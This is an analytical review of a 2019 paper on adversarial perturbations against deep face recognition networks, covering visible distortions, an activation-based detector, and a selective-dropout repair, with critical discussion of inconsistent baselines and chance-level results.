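# "Detecting and Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Robust Face Recognition" (Goswami, Agarwal, Ratha, Singh and Vatsa, 2019)

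## The 2018 finding: simple image changes defeat face recognition

Face verification means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Passport offices and police forces use software for it, and since about 2014 the best software has used deep neural networks. In *Detecting and Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Robust Face Recognition*, published in the *International Journal of Computer Vision*, Goswami, Agarwal and colleagues (2019) studied how altering the photographs affects these networks. They measured the loss of accuracy, built a detector for altered images, and tried to repair recognition by switching off the most disturbed parts of the network. The article extends their 2018 conference paper, which found that a few thin black lines or some random noise can be enough to defeat face recognition, so an attacker does not need a clever algorithm.

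### From a face to a vector

A deep network passes an image through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's numbers. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers, and the numbers they compute are the hidden-layer activations. In a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, most hidden layers consist of filters. Each filter is a small pattern detector that slides across the image and produces a map of activations, with high numbers wherever the patch beneath it fits its pattern. Filters in later layers work on the maps from earlier layers and respond to more complicated patterns.

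Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, described a face recognition design from Google that shows how this works in practice. In one version the first layer applies 64 filters, each 7 by 7 pixels, to a colour image of 220 by 220 pixels. Deeper layers have up to 384 filters and coarser maps, and the last layers condense everything into a vector of 128 numbers. Training uses three photographs at a time: a face *a*, another photograph *p* of the same person, and a photograph *n* of someone else. It adjusts the network so that, as far as possible,

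‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + α < ‖f(a) − f(n)‖²

where f(x) is the vector for image x and α is a safety margin, set at 0.2. Photographs of one person should end up close together, and photographs of different people further apart by at least the margin. Verification then needs only the distance between two vectors and a threshold: a distance below the threshold counts as a match.

Accuracy takes two numbers to report, because a looser threshold wrongly matches more pairs of different people and a stricter one wrongly rejects more pairs of the same person. The false accept rate (FAR) is the share of different-person pairs that the system wrongly accepts as a match. The genuine accept rate (GAR), which Schroff and colleagues call the validation rate, is the share of same-person pairs that it correctly accepts. Researchers usually pick the threshold that gives a fixed FAR, here 1%, and report the GAR at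 that threshold. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the FAR equals the share of same-person pairs wrongly rejected. On one test in the 2019 article, a network accepts 84.8% of same-person pairs at the equal-error threshold (an EER of 15.2%) but only 54.3% when the FAR is fixed at 1%.

### Adversarial perturbations before 2018

By 2014 Szegedy and colleagues had shown that tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image could make a network mislabel it. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, gave this a strict definition. For an image x and a classifier that assigns it the label k(x), the adversarial perturbation is the smallest change r that alters the label:

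minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to k(x + r) ≠ k(x)

These changes can be very small. Against GoogLeNet, a network that classifies everyday objects, the average DeepFool perturbation was 0.19% as long as the image, treating both as vectors. The average was 4.7% for the earlier fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step in the direction that most increases the network's error.

Goswami and colleagues use the term more loosely. For them any operation on an image that turns a right answer into a wrong one is an adversarial perturbation, however visible it is. Their article covers four existing attacks of the nearly invisible kind:

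- DeepFool treats the boundary between two labels as locally flat, moves the image to the nearest point on it, and repeats until the label changes.
- Universal perturbations accumulate such steps over many training images into one pattern that fools the network on most images.
- The Carlini-Wagner l2 attack uses gradient descent to search for a change that is short in Euclidean distance but pushes the image away from its correct class.
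- EAD, the elastic-net attack, runs a similar search but also penalises the sum of the absolute pixel changes.

The experiments probably did not use these attacks at full strength. Goswami and colleagues computed the perturbations on ImageNet, a general collection of photographs, and applied them to faces. In its original form, DeepFool tailors each perturbation to one image and one network, so an attacker who worked directly on the face images would probably do more damage.

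### The authors and the two papers

Gaurav Goswami, Akshay Agarwal, Richa Singh and Mayank Vatsa worked at IIIT-Delhi, a technical university, and Nalini Ratha worked at IBM's T. J. Watson Research Center. Singh and Vatsa, the corresponding author, supervised Goswami's doctoral thesis, *Unraveling representations for face recognition from handcrafted to deep learning* (2018). They also advised Agarwal, whose 2020 thesis on defences for computer vision won an award from the IEEE Biometrics Council. Singh and Vatsa have since moved to IIT Jodhpur, and Ratha is now at the University at Buffalo. According to IIT Jodhpur's *Mayank Vatsa* profile, Vatsa has contributed to the standards for Aadhaar, India's national identity system.

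The group first presented this work at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in *Unravelling Robustness of Deep Learning based Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks* (Goswami, Ratha and colleagues, 2018). That paper used the visible distortions and the same networks as the journal article, and included first versions of the detector and the repair method. The journal article added a third face database, the l2 and EAD attacks, an experiment on image resolution, and tests of the detector on kinds of attack missing from its training data.

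### Lines, noise and black bars

The group devised the five visible distortions as its own attacks. Two of them can be applied to any image, not just a face. To make grid occlusion (Grids), Goswami and colleagues pick random points along the top and left edges of the image and draw a one-pixel-wide black line from each to a point on the opposite edge. Each image gets between four and ten lines.

Most-significant-bit noise (xMSB) flips the highest-value bits of randomly chosen pixels. A grey pixel usually has a brightness from 0 to 255, stored in eight bits, so flipping the top bit shifts the brightness by 128, the second by 64 and the third by 32. The noise flips the top bit in 3% of the pixels, the second in 5% and the third in 10%. These selections can overlap, so at most 18% of the pixels change. Flipping the least significant bit instead had no effect on recognition.

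The other three distortions depend on where the face is. A software library, DLIB, finds landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and a program then blacks out one of three regions: the forehead and brows, a band across the eyes that spans the full width of the image, or a beard-shaped area around the mouth and jaw.

The group modelled these changes on everyday problems, such as a laminated photograph in an old passport or a man who has grown a beard. None of them requires any knowledge of the network under attack, so they are easy to apply and can be used against any system. For the same reason, they are uneven as evidence of a defect in deep learning. A black band over the eyes destroys information that any recogniser, including a human, would use, so a failure on such an image is not obviously a defect of deep learning. Grids and xMSB are better evidence, since most of the face is still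 there.

### How the test worked

Goswami and colleagues tested four deep networks as published, without fine-tuning. OpenFace is an open implementation of the FaceNet design. VGG-Face is a convolutional network trained on 2.6 million images of 2,622 people. LightCNN is a smaller convolutional network trained on data from 99,891 people. L-CSSE is a supervised autoencoder, a network that learns both to reconstruct its input and to tell classes apart. For comparison, they also tested a commercial matcher whose algorithm is secret but is known not to use deep learning.

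The faces came from three public databases:

- PaSC, the Point and Shoot Challenge, supplied 4,688 frontal snapshots of 293 people. Half of them served as queries and half as targets, which gives about 5.5 million comparisons.
- MEDS, the Multiple Encounters Dataset, supplied 858 frontal images of generally higher quality.
- MBGC, the Multiple Biometric Grand Challenge, supplied 34,729 images of 570 people in two versions: one with 90 pixels between the eyes and files of 8 KB, the other with 120 pixels and 20 KB.

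For each distortion, they altered a random half of the images and recomputed all the comparisons. As a result, neither image was altered in about a quarter of the comparisons.

### The damage

The table gives the GAR in percent at 1% FAR, as printed in the 2019 article.

| Database | System | Undistorted | Grids | xMSB | Eye region | Forehead and brow | Beard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEDS | Commercial matcher | 24.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 | 0.0 | 19.0 | 24.8 |
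| MEDS | OpenFace | 66.7 | 49.5 | 43.8 | 16.4 | 47.9 | 48.2 |
| MEDS | VGG-Face | 60.1 | 50.3 | 45.0 | 10.9 | 25.7 | 47.7 |
| MEDS | LightCNN | 89.3 | 80.1 | 71.5 | 26.7 | 62.8 | 70.7 |
| MEDS | L-CSSE | 89.1 | 81.9 | 83.4 | 27.3 | 55.8 | 70.5 |
| PaSC | Commercial matcher | 40.3 | 24.3 | 19.1 | 0.0 | 13.0 | 6.2 |
| PaSC | OpenFace | 39.4 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 6.5 | 14.9 | 22.6 |
| PaSC | VGG-Face | 31.2 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 8.8 | 15.2 | 24.0 |
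| PaSC | LightCNN | 60.1 | 24.6 | 29.5 | 24.4 | 31.9 | 38.1 |
| PaSC | L-CSSE | 61.2 | 43.1 | 36.9 | 39.1 | 29.4 | 39.8 |

The most striking losses are on PaSC. With a few thin lines on half the photographs, OpenFace falls from 39.4 to 10.1, LightCNN from 60.1 to 24.6, L-CSSE from 61.2 to 43.1, and the commercial matcher from 40.3 to 24.3. The losses on MEDS and MBGC are moderate. On MEDS, each of the deep networks loses between 7 and 17 points with the same lines. On the 20 KB version of MBGC, distortion lowers LightCNN from 88.5 to 75.9 and VGG-Face from 52.7 to 44.3.

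Some of the PaSC numbers are lower than expected, given that the test leaves a quarter of the comparisons untouched. If the threshold had not changed, those clean pairs alone would have kept OpenFace near 10% and VGG-Face near 8%. Yet OpenFace falls to 6.5% under the eye band, and VGG-Face falls to 3.2% under Grids and 1.3% under noise. The threshold probably moved. If the network scores altered photographs of different people as similar, those pairs use up the 1% allowance of false accepts, and the threshold has to become stricter for all pairs, including clean ones. Goswami and colleagues report only the combined figure. With a threshold fixed in advance, part of the damage would presumably appear as strangers being accepted, and less of it as genuine users being rejected.

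The same arithmetic applies to the commercial matcher's zeros under eye occlusion. The matcher must have rejected almost all the clean genuine pairs too, either because the black bands made different people look alike or because of how it scores images it cannot process. Goswami and colleagues suggest that too little of the face remains in the low-resolution PaSC images for the matcher to use. That may well be part of the explanation, but it does not account for the rejected clean pairs or the zero on the better-quality MEDS images.

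The nearly invisible attacks did less harm. DeepFool cut VGG-Face's GAR from 54.3 to 28.6 on PaSC but left it almost unchanged on MEDS (78.4 before, 78.8 after). Goswami and colleagues observed in the 2018 paper that simple image operations do as much harm on PaSC as learned attacks. Their results support this, but the learned attacks were computed on ImageNet, so the comparison does not show whether lines and noise do as much harm as a DeepFool attack tailored to face recognition.

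The contrast between the two databases led the group to suspect that image quality was the cause. For the journal article, they shrank the MEDS images step by step before adding the perturbations, then divided VGG-Face's GAR on the perturbed images by its GAR on the originals. The ratio fell consistently as the resolution dropped, meaning that the same attack does more harm to a smaller image. This would matter for surveillance footage and cheap cameras. The MBGC results do not show the same pattern. LightCNN keeps about 87% of its undistorted GAR on the smaller, more compressed version and 86% on the larger one, while VGG-Face keeps 85% and 84%. The two versions may be too similar in resolution for the effect to appear.

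### Two baselines for VGG-Face

The undistorted scores for VGG-Face in the table, 60.1 on MEDS and 31.2 on PaSC, are not the only ones in the article. Where Goswami and colleagues report on the repair method, the same network on the same databases, again at 1% FAR, starts from 78.4 and 54.3. The Grids loss on PaSC is therefore either 28 points or 51. (LightCNN's baseline on PaSC also differs between the tables, but only by 0.4 points.)

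The discrepancy goes back to the 2018 paper. Its damage table lists the higher VGG-Face baselines, 78.4 on MEDS and 54.3 on PaSC, beside the same distorted scores as in the journal article. Its running text, however, gives the VGG-Face loss from Grids on PaSC as 28.1 points, which fits a baseline of about 31, not 54. The text also gives the range of the deep networks on undistorted MEDS images as 60–89%, but if VGG-Face scored 78.4, the lowest of the four would be OpenFace at 66.7, not 60. So the group already had both sets of numbers by then, and the journal article changed the damage table to match the text but kept the higher values elsewhere.

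Goswami and colleagues do not explain the different baselines in either paper, and Springer's page for *Detecting and Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Robust Face Recognition* shows no correction. The baselines could come from different network set-ups, or one could be a mistake. The distorted scores are identical in both papers, so at most one baseline can be the right one to compare them with.

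### Do deep networks suffer more than the older matcher?

The abstract of the 2018 paper described the distortions as "well handled by shallow learning methods" (older techniques without deep networks). The journal abstract omits this phrase, but Goswami and colleagues still conclude that deep networks lose more performance than the commercial matcher, except under occlusions. Whether this is true depends on how the loss is measured. The next table gives the loss under Grids and xMSB in percentage points and, in brackets, as a share of the undistorted GAR.

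| System | MEDS, Grids | MEDS, xMSB | PaSC, Grids | PaSC, xMSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial matcher | 3.2 (13%) | 9.6 (40%) | 16.0 (40%) | 21.2 (53%) |
| OpenFace | 17.2 (26%) | 22.9 (34%) | 29.3 (74%) | 29.3 (74%) |
| VGG-Face, lower baseline | 9.8 (16%) | 15.1 (25%) | 28.0 (90%) | 29.9 (96%) |
| VGG-Face, higher baseline | 28.1 (36%) | 33.4 (43%) | 51.1 (94%) | 53.0 (98%) |
| LightCNN | 9.2 (10%) | 17.8 (20%) | 35.5 (59%) | 30.6 (51%) |
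| L-CSSE | 7.2 (8%) | 5.7 (6%) | 18.1 (30%) | 24.3 (40%) |

The claim nearly always holds when losses are measured in points; the one exception is L-CSSE under noise on MEDS. But the matcher starts at only 24.1 on MEDS, so it has few points to lose. Under noise it loses 9.6 of them, or about 40%, while LightCNN loses 17.8 of its 89.3, or about 20%. Measured as a share of the starting score, L-CSSE loses less than the matcher in all four columns, and LightCNN does in three. Goswami and colleagues credit the autoencoder design for L-CSSE's tolerance of noise. VGG-Face under noise on MEDS loses a smaller share than the matcher if the lower baseline is used, and a slightly larger share if the higher one is used.

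On the PaSC snapshots, OpenFace and VGG-Face lose far more than the matcher under lines and noise, whichever way the loss is counted. Both also end up well below it, at 10.1 and 3.2 under Grids against the matcher's 24.3. On MEDS, however, all four deep networks accept more genuine pairs with lines or noise on the images than the matcher does on clean ones.

The exception for occlusions is also less consistent than the article suggests. Covering the eyes reduces the matcher's score to zero on both databases, and a beard mask on PaSC removes 34 of its 40 points, more than any deep network loses. On MEDS, however, the beard mask slightly raises the matcher's score, from 24.1 to 24.8, while each of the deep networks loses at least 12 points. These differences are hard to attribute to deep learning itself, because the matcher is a single commercial product with an undisclosed algorithm, and the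 networks differ from one another about as much as they differ from it.

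## Detecting altered faces from hidden-layer activations

A system that could recognise altered photographs could refuse them or pass them to a person instead of giving a wrong answer. Goswami and colleagues built a detector that uses the hidden-layer activations the recognition network already computes. When they plotted VGG-Face's filter maps for faces with black lines or a beard mask, many maps mostly showed the distortion and not the face. They reasoned that since altering a photograph changes the final vector, it must also change the layers before it. A face whose activations are far from normal is therefore suspect.

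### From activations to a verdict

"Normal" here means average. Goswami and colleagues took 40,000 frontal faces at random from Multi-PIE, a face collection from Carnegie Mellon University, ran them through the network and averaged every activation. For layer i the average is

μᵢ = (1/N) Σⱼ φᵢ(Iⱼ)

where φᵢ(Iⱼ) is the list of activations that face Iⱼ produces in layer i, and N is 40,000. The average μᵢ is a list of the same length, with one number for each unit (the part of the network that computes one activation).

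For a new image I, the detector then computes how far each layer is from its average. It uses the Canberra distance:

Ψᵢ(I, μ) = Σ_z |φᵢ(I)_z − μᵢ_z| / (|φᵢ(I)_z| + |μᵢ_z|)

where z runs over all the units in the layer. Suppose a layer had only four units, with activations (2, 0.5, 0, 4) for the new image and averages (1, 0.5, 1, 4). The distance would be

1/3 + 0/1 + 1/1 + 0/8 = 1/3 + 0 + 1 + 0 ≈ 1.33

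No term in the Canberra distance can exceed 1, and a unit whose activation drops to zero always contributes 1, however small its usual value. If the third average were 0.01 instead of 1, the Canberra distance would still be 1.33, while the ordinary Euclidean distance would drop from 1.41 to 1.00. Weak units can therefore affect the Canberra distance as much as strong ones. This seems to help, since on MEDS the Canberra distance gave an accuracy at least 4.6% better than the Euclidean distance, the sum of absolute differences or the cosine measure.

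Even clean faces score well above zero. VGG-Face sets negative values to zero, so many units output zero on any given face, while their averages over 40,000 faces are nearly all positive. Each unit that outputs zero adds 1 to the distance, so the distance is largely a count of these units. An alteration could raise or lower that count, so flagging faces whose distance exceeds a fixed threshold might not work.

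Goswami and colleagues instead gave the distances to a support vector machine (SVM), a standard method for sorting items into two classes. Each layer gives one distance, so an image has 20 distances for VGG-Face and 13 for LightCNN, the two networks they used. The SVM treats each image as a point with these distances as its coordinates. Training finds a boundary between the clean and distorted images with as wide a gap as possible on both sides, though some points may end up on the wrong side. A new image's score depends on which side of the boundary it falls and how far away it is, and the operator chooses the score that triggers an alarm.

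The training set consisted of 10,000 clean faces from Multi-PIE and 10,000 distorted ones, 2,000 for each of the five visible distortions. In the 2018 paper, Goswami and colleagues used a smaller set for DeepFool, with clean and perturbed versions of 1,680 faces. For the journal article, they also tried a neural network in place of the SVM, but it did 20 to 30% worse.

### Earlier detectors based on activations

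Other groups had already used hidden-layer activations to detect attacks. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small second network to one intermediate layer of an image classifier and trained it to tell clean from perturbed images using that layer's complete activation maps.

In *SafetyNet*, Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017) used only late layers and reduced each activation to a coarse code, which in the simplest version was "on" or "off". An SVM then compared the resulting pattern with those of training examples. In *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, Li and Li (2016) computed several statistics for every filter, such as its extreme values and quartiles. They passed these to a chain of SVMs, one per layer, and clearly clean images left the chain early. The chain reached 90.7% accuracy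 on VGG-16, a network that recognizes everyday objects, and 83.4% on the shallower AlexNet.

The face detector condenses the activations much further than any of these. Its 20 numbers measure how unusual each layer's activations are, but not which filters or which part of the face are responsible. It is probably closer to SafetyNet than the formulas suggest, because the Canberra distance roughly reflects how many units are silent, while SafetyNet's on-off code records which ones. Using so few numbers makes the detector easy to train and less able to fit the peculiarities of one photo collection, but two quite different disturbances can produce the same distances.

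### Accuracy on distortions from the training set

Goswami and colleagues trained their detector only on Multi-PIE and tested it on MEDS, PaSC and MBGC. In each test, half of the images were clean and half had the distortion being tested, so guessing would score 50%. They report accuracy at the equal error rate, so an accuracy of 85% means that the detector misses 15% of the distorted images and wrongly flags 15% of the clean ones.

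They compared the detector with two others, neither of them designed for faces:

- Adaptive noise reduction comes from Liang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction*. It coarsens the image's brightness levels, smooths the image if it is complex enough, and raises an alarm if the classifier's label changes. As published, it needs no examples of attacks.
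- Bayesian uncertainty comes from Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*. It runs the image through the network 50 times with random units switched off and measures how much the outputs vary. The published method combines this with an estimate of how close the last hidden layer's activations are to those of training images with the same label.

The table gives the accuracy in percent for the five visible distortions.

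| Database | Distortion | Canberra, VGG-Face | Canberra, LightCNN | Adaptive noise reduction | Bayesian uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEDS | Grids | 84.4 | 68.4 | 62.1 | 62.4 |
| MEDS | xMSB | 85.4 | 92.9 | 80.2 | 80.9 |
| MEDS | Eye region | 86.0 | 91.9 | 80.4 | 80.0 |
| MEDS | Forehead and brow | 84.4 | 92.9 | 79.8 | 79.6 |
| MEDS | Beard | 86.8 | 92.2 | 81.2 | 80.9 |
| PaSC | Grids | 99.9 | 89.7 | 85.1 | 85.7 |
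| PaSC | xMSB | 99.8 | 93.2 | 88.2 | 87.9 |
| PaSC | Eye region | 99.7 | 90.6 | 84.9 | 84.6 |
| PaSC | Forehead and brow | 99.8 | 81.7 | 78.3 | 77.8 |
| PaSC | Beard | 99.8 | 89.5 | 83.4 | 85.1 |

The new detector outperforms the other detectors in every comparison. With VGG-Face, it is almost perfect on PaSC and leads the better competing detector by 12 to 22 points. Its lead on MEDS is about 5 points, except for Grids, where it is 22. With LightCNN, its lead on PaSC is only 3 to 6 points.

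Goswami and colleagues report that when training includes examples of the nearly invisible attacks, their detector beats both rivals by at least 11% on those attacks. The exception is DeepFool on MEDS, where the lead is just over 3%. They suggest that the perturbations are harder to detect in better photographs, where they also do little harm to recognition.

Measures of image quality were much less useful. Goswami and colleagues trained the same kind of SVM on each image's quality score, using three different measures. A face-specific measure scored between 53.5 and 61.8%, and BIQI between 47.4 and 66.6%. The third, SSEQ, never exceeded 51.4% and fell to 16.1% for noise on PaSC. Reversing every verdict in that case would give 83.9%, so SSEQ separates the two groups quite well but labels them the wrong way round. Presumably the rule that suited the mixed distortions of Multi-PIE was the reverse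 of the one needed for noisy snapshots.

Two simpler methods also failed. SVMs trained on standard texture features were at least 25% less accurate than the new detector. Face-detection software still found a face in about 60% of the distorted images, so checking whether it finds one would miss most of the alterations. Goswami and colleagues did not test a program written to look for straight black lines or solid black bars, which might have been a stronger comparison on four of the five distortions.

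### How many layers does the detector need?

Most of the information is in very few layers. When Goswami and colleagues kept only the single most useful of VGG-Face's 20 distances, average accuracy was still 95.8% on PaSC and 79.3% on MEDS. The best six distances gave 96.9% and 81.7%, and all 20 gave 99.8% and 85.4%.

The number of layers is probably less important than how a particular network responds to a particular distortion. Goswami et al. attribute LightCNN's lower scores to its smaller depth, which leaves the SVM only 13 distances to work with. This explanation is doubtful because a single VGG-Face layer does better on PaSC than all 13 LightCNN layers together, which average 88.9%. On MEDS, LightCNN is ahead on four of the five distortions and has a higher average, 87.7% against 85.4%, even though it scores only 68.4% on Grids.

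The false alarms came mainly from clean photographs that were of exceptionally poor quality or had very bright or very dark lighting. Goswami and colleagues give lighting as one reason for the weaker results on MEDS, which has more extreme lighting cases than PaSC. This explanation fits VGG-Face, whose accuracy is about 14 points lower on MEDS, but it fits LightCNN less well, because LightCNN is more accurate on MEDS for three of the five distortions.

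False alarms matter more in practice than on a test set where half the images are unaltered. Suppose that one in a thousand photographs sent to a passport office were altered. A detector that missed 15% of altered photographs and wrongly flagged 15% of unaltered ones would raise about 175 false alarms for every altered photograph it caught. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more attacks. The operator would also have to set the threshold in advance, whereas the equal-error threshold is chosen using the test results. If the lighting at a new site differed from that in the training photographs, the threshold could be badly wrong.

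### Attacks missing from the training set

A real attacker need not use a distortion that the defender has trained on. For the journal article, Goswami and colleagues therefore trained the VGG-Face detector on all the perturbations but one and tested it on the one left out. They treated the five visible distortions as a single group for this purpose. The training images again came from Multi-PIE, so both the attack and the photo collection were new to the detector. These are the accuracies in percent:

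| Unseen attack | MEDS: Canberra | MEDS: Bayesian uncertainty | MEDS: adaptive noise reduction | PaSC: Canberra | PaSC: Bayesian uncertainty | PaSC: adaptive noise reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 56.1 | 38.2 | 38.9 | 50.6 | 34.4 | 34.1 |
| Universal | 53.4 | 40.8 | 41.3 | 63.2 | 46.7 | 47.1 |
| l2 | 55.5 | 38.6 | 39.2 | 63.6 | 39.2 | 40.1 |
| EAD | 59.2 | 40.6 | 41.5 | 62.7 | 42.1 | 42.2 |
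| Visible distortions | 58.1 | 37.6 | 38.9 | 53.9 | 32.2 | 32.8 |

Goswami and colleagues conclude from these results that their detector generalises better to attacks it has never seen. It does outperform the two rivals, by at least 12 points on MEDS and 16 on PaSC, but guessing also beats both rivals in every row. The new detector beats guessing by 3 to 9 points on MEDS and by 1 to 14 on PaSC. Its 50.6% for DeepFool on PaSC is indistinguishable from chance. On the visible distortions in PaSC, it scores 53.9%, compared with nearly 100% when it had been trained on them.

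Even training on a closely related attack did not help the detector much. EAD runs almost the same search as the l2 attack, but when the training examples included the l2 attack and left out EAD, the detector reached only 59.2% and 62.7% on EAD.

All 20 of the rival detectors' results are below 50%, which makes the comparison questionable. Reversing every classification would improve each result, and Bayesian uncertainty would then beat the new detector in seven of the ten tests. A defender could not know in advance to reverse them, but a detector with no information about the attack should score close to 50%, not 32%.

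Adaptive noise reduction, as Liang and colleagues published it, does not train on attacks, so leaving an attack out of the training set should not affect it. Yet its accuracy on the visible distortions in PaSC falls from between 78 and 88% to 32.8%. Goswami and colleagues write that they trained all three detectors on the same data, which suggests that they added a trained component to this one. They do not describe how they adapted either competing detector to face recognition, so the poor results may come from the adaptation rather than the original methods.

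Earlier detectors sometimes did better on new attacks, although in easier conditions. Metzen and colleagues tested theirs on ten classes of everyday images, where chance accuracy was also 50%, and the detectors scored 61 to 89% on attacks missing from their training. Accuracy changed when the training and test attacks were swapped. A detector trained on the fast gradient sign method scored 61% on one version of DeepFool, while a detector trained on that version scored 84% on the fast gradient sign method. Lu and colleagues also found that SafetyNet lost relatively little accuracy on new attacks. Both studies used training and test images from the same collection, whereas the altered-face detector was tested on a new collection as well as new attacks.

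Li and Li reached 97.3% on an unseen attack, but that attack produced artificial patterns that are easy to tell apart from photographs. A detector that scores high on one unseen attack may therefore still miss another that is much less conspicuous. Goswami and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem at the end of the journal article, where they say that the defence still has to become robust to unseen attacks. In the abstract, however, they claim to detect both visible and nearly invisible attacks "with very high accuracy", without adding that this holds only for attacks in the training set.

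### The attacker in these tests

Goswami and colleagues also tested detection against a fairly weak attacker. As in the recognition tests, they computed the learned perturbations on ImageNet and then applied them to faces. It is unclear which way this biases the detection results, because a perturbation made for a particular face could be smaller and so harder to detect, or it could disturb the later layers more and so be easier to detect.

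Some of the attacks in the tests were harmless. DeepFool left VGG-Face's genuine accept rate on MEDS practically unchanged, so a detector that missed those images would have let through photographs that the network could still match. The detection accuracies measure how well the detector finds altered images, whether or not the alterations would have caused errors.

None of the attacks in these experiments was designed to evade the detector. Even the learned attacks aimed only to change a classifier's answer. Defences of this kind often weaken against attackers who know about them, as Metzen and colleagues and Liang and colleagues had both reported by 2017. Goswami and colleagues did not test their detector, which uses Canberra distances, against such attackers, so even the 99.9% result on PaSC applies only to attackers who are unaware of the detector and use a distortion it was trained on.

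## Selective dropout: repairing recognition by switching off filters

The simplest response to a flagged photograph is to reject it, but this also turns away honest users whose pictures were flagged by mistake. In the 2018 paper, Goswami and colleagues wanted to correct altered images without rejecting more of them. They suspected that a few filters react so strongly to a distortion that they corrupt the final vector. If so, switching off those filters should bring the vector closer to the one for the clean face. They called this method selective dropout.

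### How the method works

The preparation happens once, on faces from Multi-PIE, the collection that also supplied the detector's training images. Goswami and colleagues took 10,000 faces and applied each of the five visible distortions to 2,000 of them. They ran the clean and distorted versions of every face through the network and gave filter j in layer i the score

εᵢⱼ = Σₖ ‖φᵢⱼ(Iₖ) − φᵢⱼ(I′ₖ)‖

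where Iₖ is a distorted face, I′ₖ is the clean version of the same face, and φᵢⱼ is the map of activations that the filter produces. The double bars stand for the Euclidean length of the difference between the two maps. A filter that responds to both versions in nearly the same way gets a low score.

The scores decide which filters to remove:

1. Add up the scores in each layer and choose the η layers with the largest totals.
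2. In each of those layers, take the fraction κ of filters with the highest scores and set their weights to zero, so that they no longer carry any information about the image.
3. Before computing the vector for a photograph, smooth it with a 5 × 5 median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of the 25 pixels in the square around it.

With κ = 0.05, a layer of 512 filters loses about 26. Goswami and colleagues tried combinations of η and κ on the training faces and kept the one with the best verification performance. Their main results for VGG-Face match η = 3 and κ = 0.05, which would switch off about 78 filters if all three layers had 512.

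The system repairs only the photographs that the detector flags and runs all others through the full network. When it compares an altered photograph with a clean one, as it does in about half of the test comparisons, it therefore compares a vector from the reduced network with one from the full network. This mismatch might reduce accuracy somewhat, but the article does not examine it.

### The difference from ordinary dropout

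Ordinary dropout is applied during training. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) switched off each hidden unit with a probability of one half every time they showed the network a training example. Each unit therefore had to learn something useful without relying on particular other units. At test time they used all the units and halved their outgoing weights, since about twice as many were active.

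Selective dropout, by contrast, leaves training unchanged and switches off the same filters for every flagged image at test time. The remaining filters were not trained to work without the missing ones, and Goswami and colleagues do not describe adjusting the other weights to compensate. The method is closer to pruning, the permanent removal of parts of a network, except that the complete network stays available for images the detector does not flag.

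### Strongly active filters get higher scores

The score as printed does not adjust for how active a filter usually is. Suppose one filter's map has a length of 200 on clean faces and a distortion changes it by 20, while another's has a length of 5 and changes by 5. Selective dropout would remove the first filter, which scores 20, rather than the second, which scores 5, even though the first changed by only a tenth and the second by as much as its entire usual response. Layers with many filters or large maps also tend to have larger totals, so the choice of layers may partly reflect their size.

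The detector does not have this problem, because the Canberra distance divides every difference by the size of the two activations. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, scored filters in a very similar way but divided the change by the number of values in the map. To compare layers, they also computed a ratio that divides the change by the filter's response to the clean image. In the example above, the ratio would be 0.1 for the first filter and 1 for the second, which reverses their ranking.

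### How much accuracy the repair recovers

The next table gives the GAR in percent at 1% FAR. The last column gives the share of lost accuracy that the repair recovered.

| Network | Database | Clean | Distorted | Repaired | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightCNN | PaSC | 60.5 | 25.9 | 36.2 | 30% |
| LightCNN | MEDS | 89.3 | 41.6 | 61.3 | 41% |
| LightCNN | MBGC (8 KB) | 86.9 | 75.4 | 86.2 | 94% |
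| LightCNN | MBGC (20 KB) | 88.5 | 75.9 | 86.4 | 83% |
| VGG-Face | PaSC | 54.3 | 14.6 | 24.8 | 26% |
| VGG-Face | MEDS | 78.4 | 30.5 | 40.6 | 21% |
| VGG-Face | MBGC (8 KB) | 51.8 | 44.1 | 49.5 | 70% |
| VGG-Face | MBGC (20 KB) | 52.7 | 44.3 | 50.3 | 71% |

The repair helps in all eight cases. *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020), a survey of the field, also describes the method as improving recognition by discarding the most affected responses.

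The example that Goswami and colleagues chose for their text, LightCNN on the 20 KB version of MBGC, shows less clearly how much selective dropout helps. The repaired network ends up only 2.1 points below its clean score, but distortion had lowered that score by only 12.6 points, compared with 34.6 on PaSC and 47.7 on MEDS. The gain is between 10.1 and 10.8 points in five of the table's eight cases. A gain of 10 points nearly cancels the damage on MBGC but leaves most of it in place on PaSC. After the repair, LightCNN still rejects 64% of the same-person pairs on PaSC, compared with 40% when the images are clean.

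The 2018 paper reported the same figures for PaSC and MEDS and had no MBGC results, so its best recovery was 41%. VGG-Face has two published baselines, and its shares also depend on which is right. With the lower baselines, the shares would be 61% on PaSC and 34% on MEDS.

It is also unclear what the "distorted" scores measure. In the article's damage table, LightCNN's scores on MEDS under the five visible distortions average 62.4, and only the eye band lowers the score below 60. In the repair table, the distorted score before repair is 41.6. Goswami and colleagues may have pooled the five distortions into one test with a single threshold, so that the eye bands could have lowered the result for all of them, but they do not explain this. The repaired score of 61.3 is no better than the unrepaired average of 62.4 in the damage table.

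Goswami et al. also do not give separate repair results for each distortion. Removing filters might help with lines and noise, which leave most of the face visible, but it cannot recover eyes covered by a black band.

### The median filter and the filter removal, tested separately

Goswami and colleagues also tested the two parts of the method separately. For LightCNN on PaSC, using only the median filter raised the GAR from 25.9 to 28.6, only removing network filters raised it to 31.1, and doing both raised it to 36.2. The table shows the gains over the distorted score, in percentage points.

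| Network | Database | Median filter only | Filter removal only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightCNN | PaSC | 2.7 | 5.2 | 10.3 |
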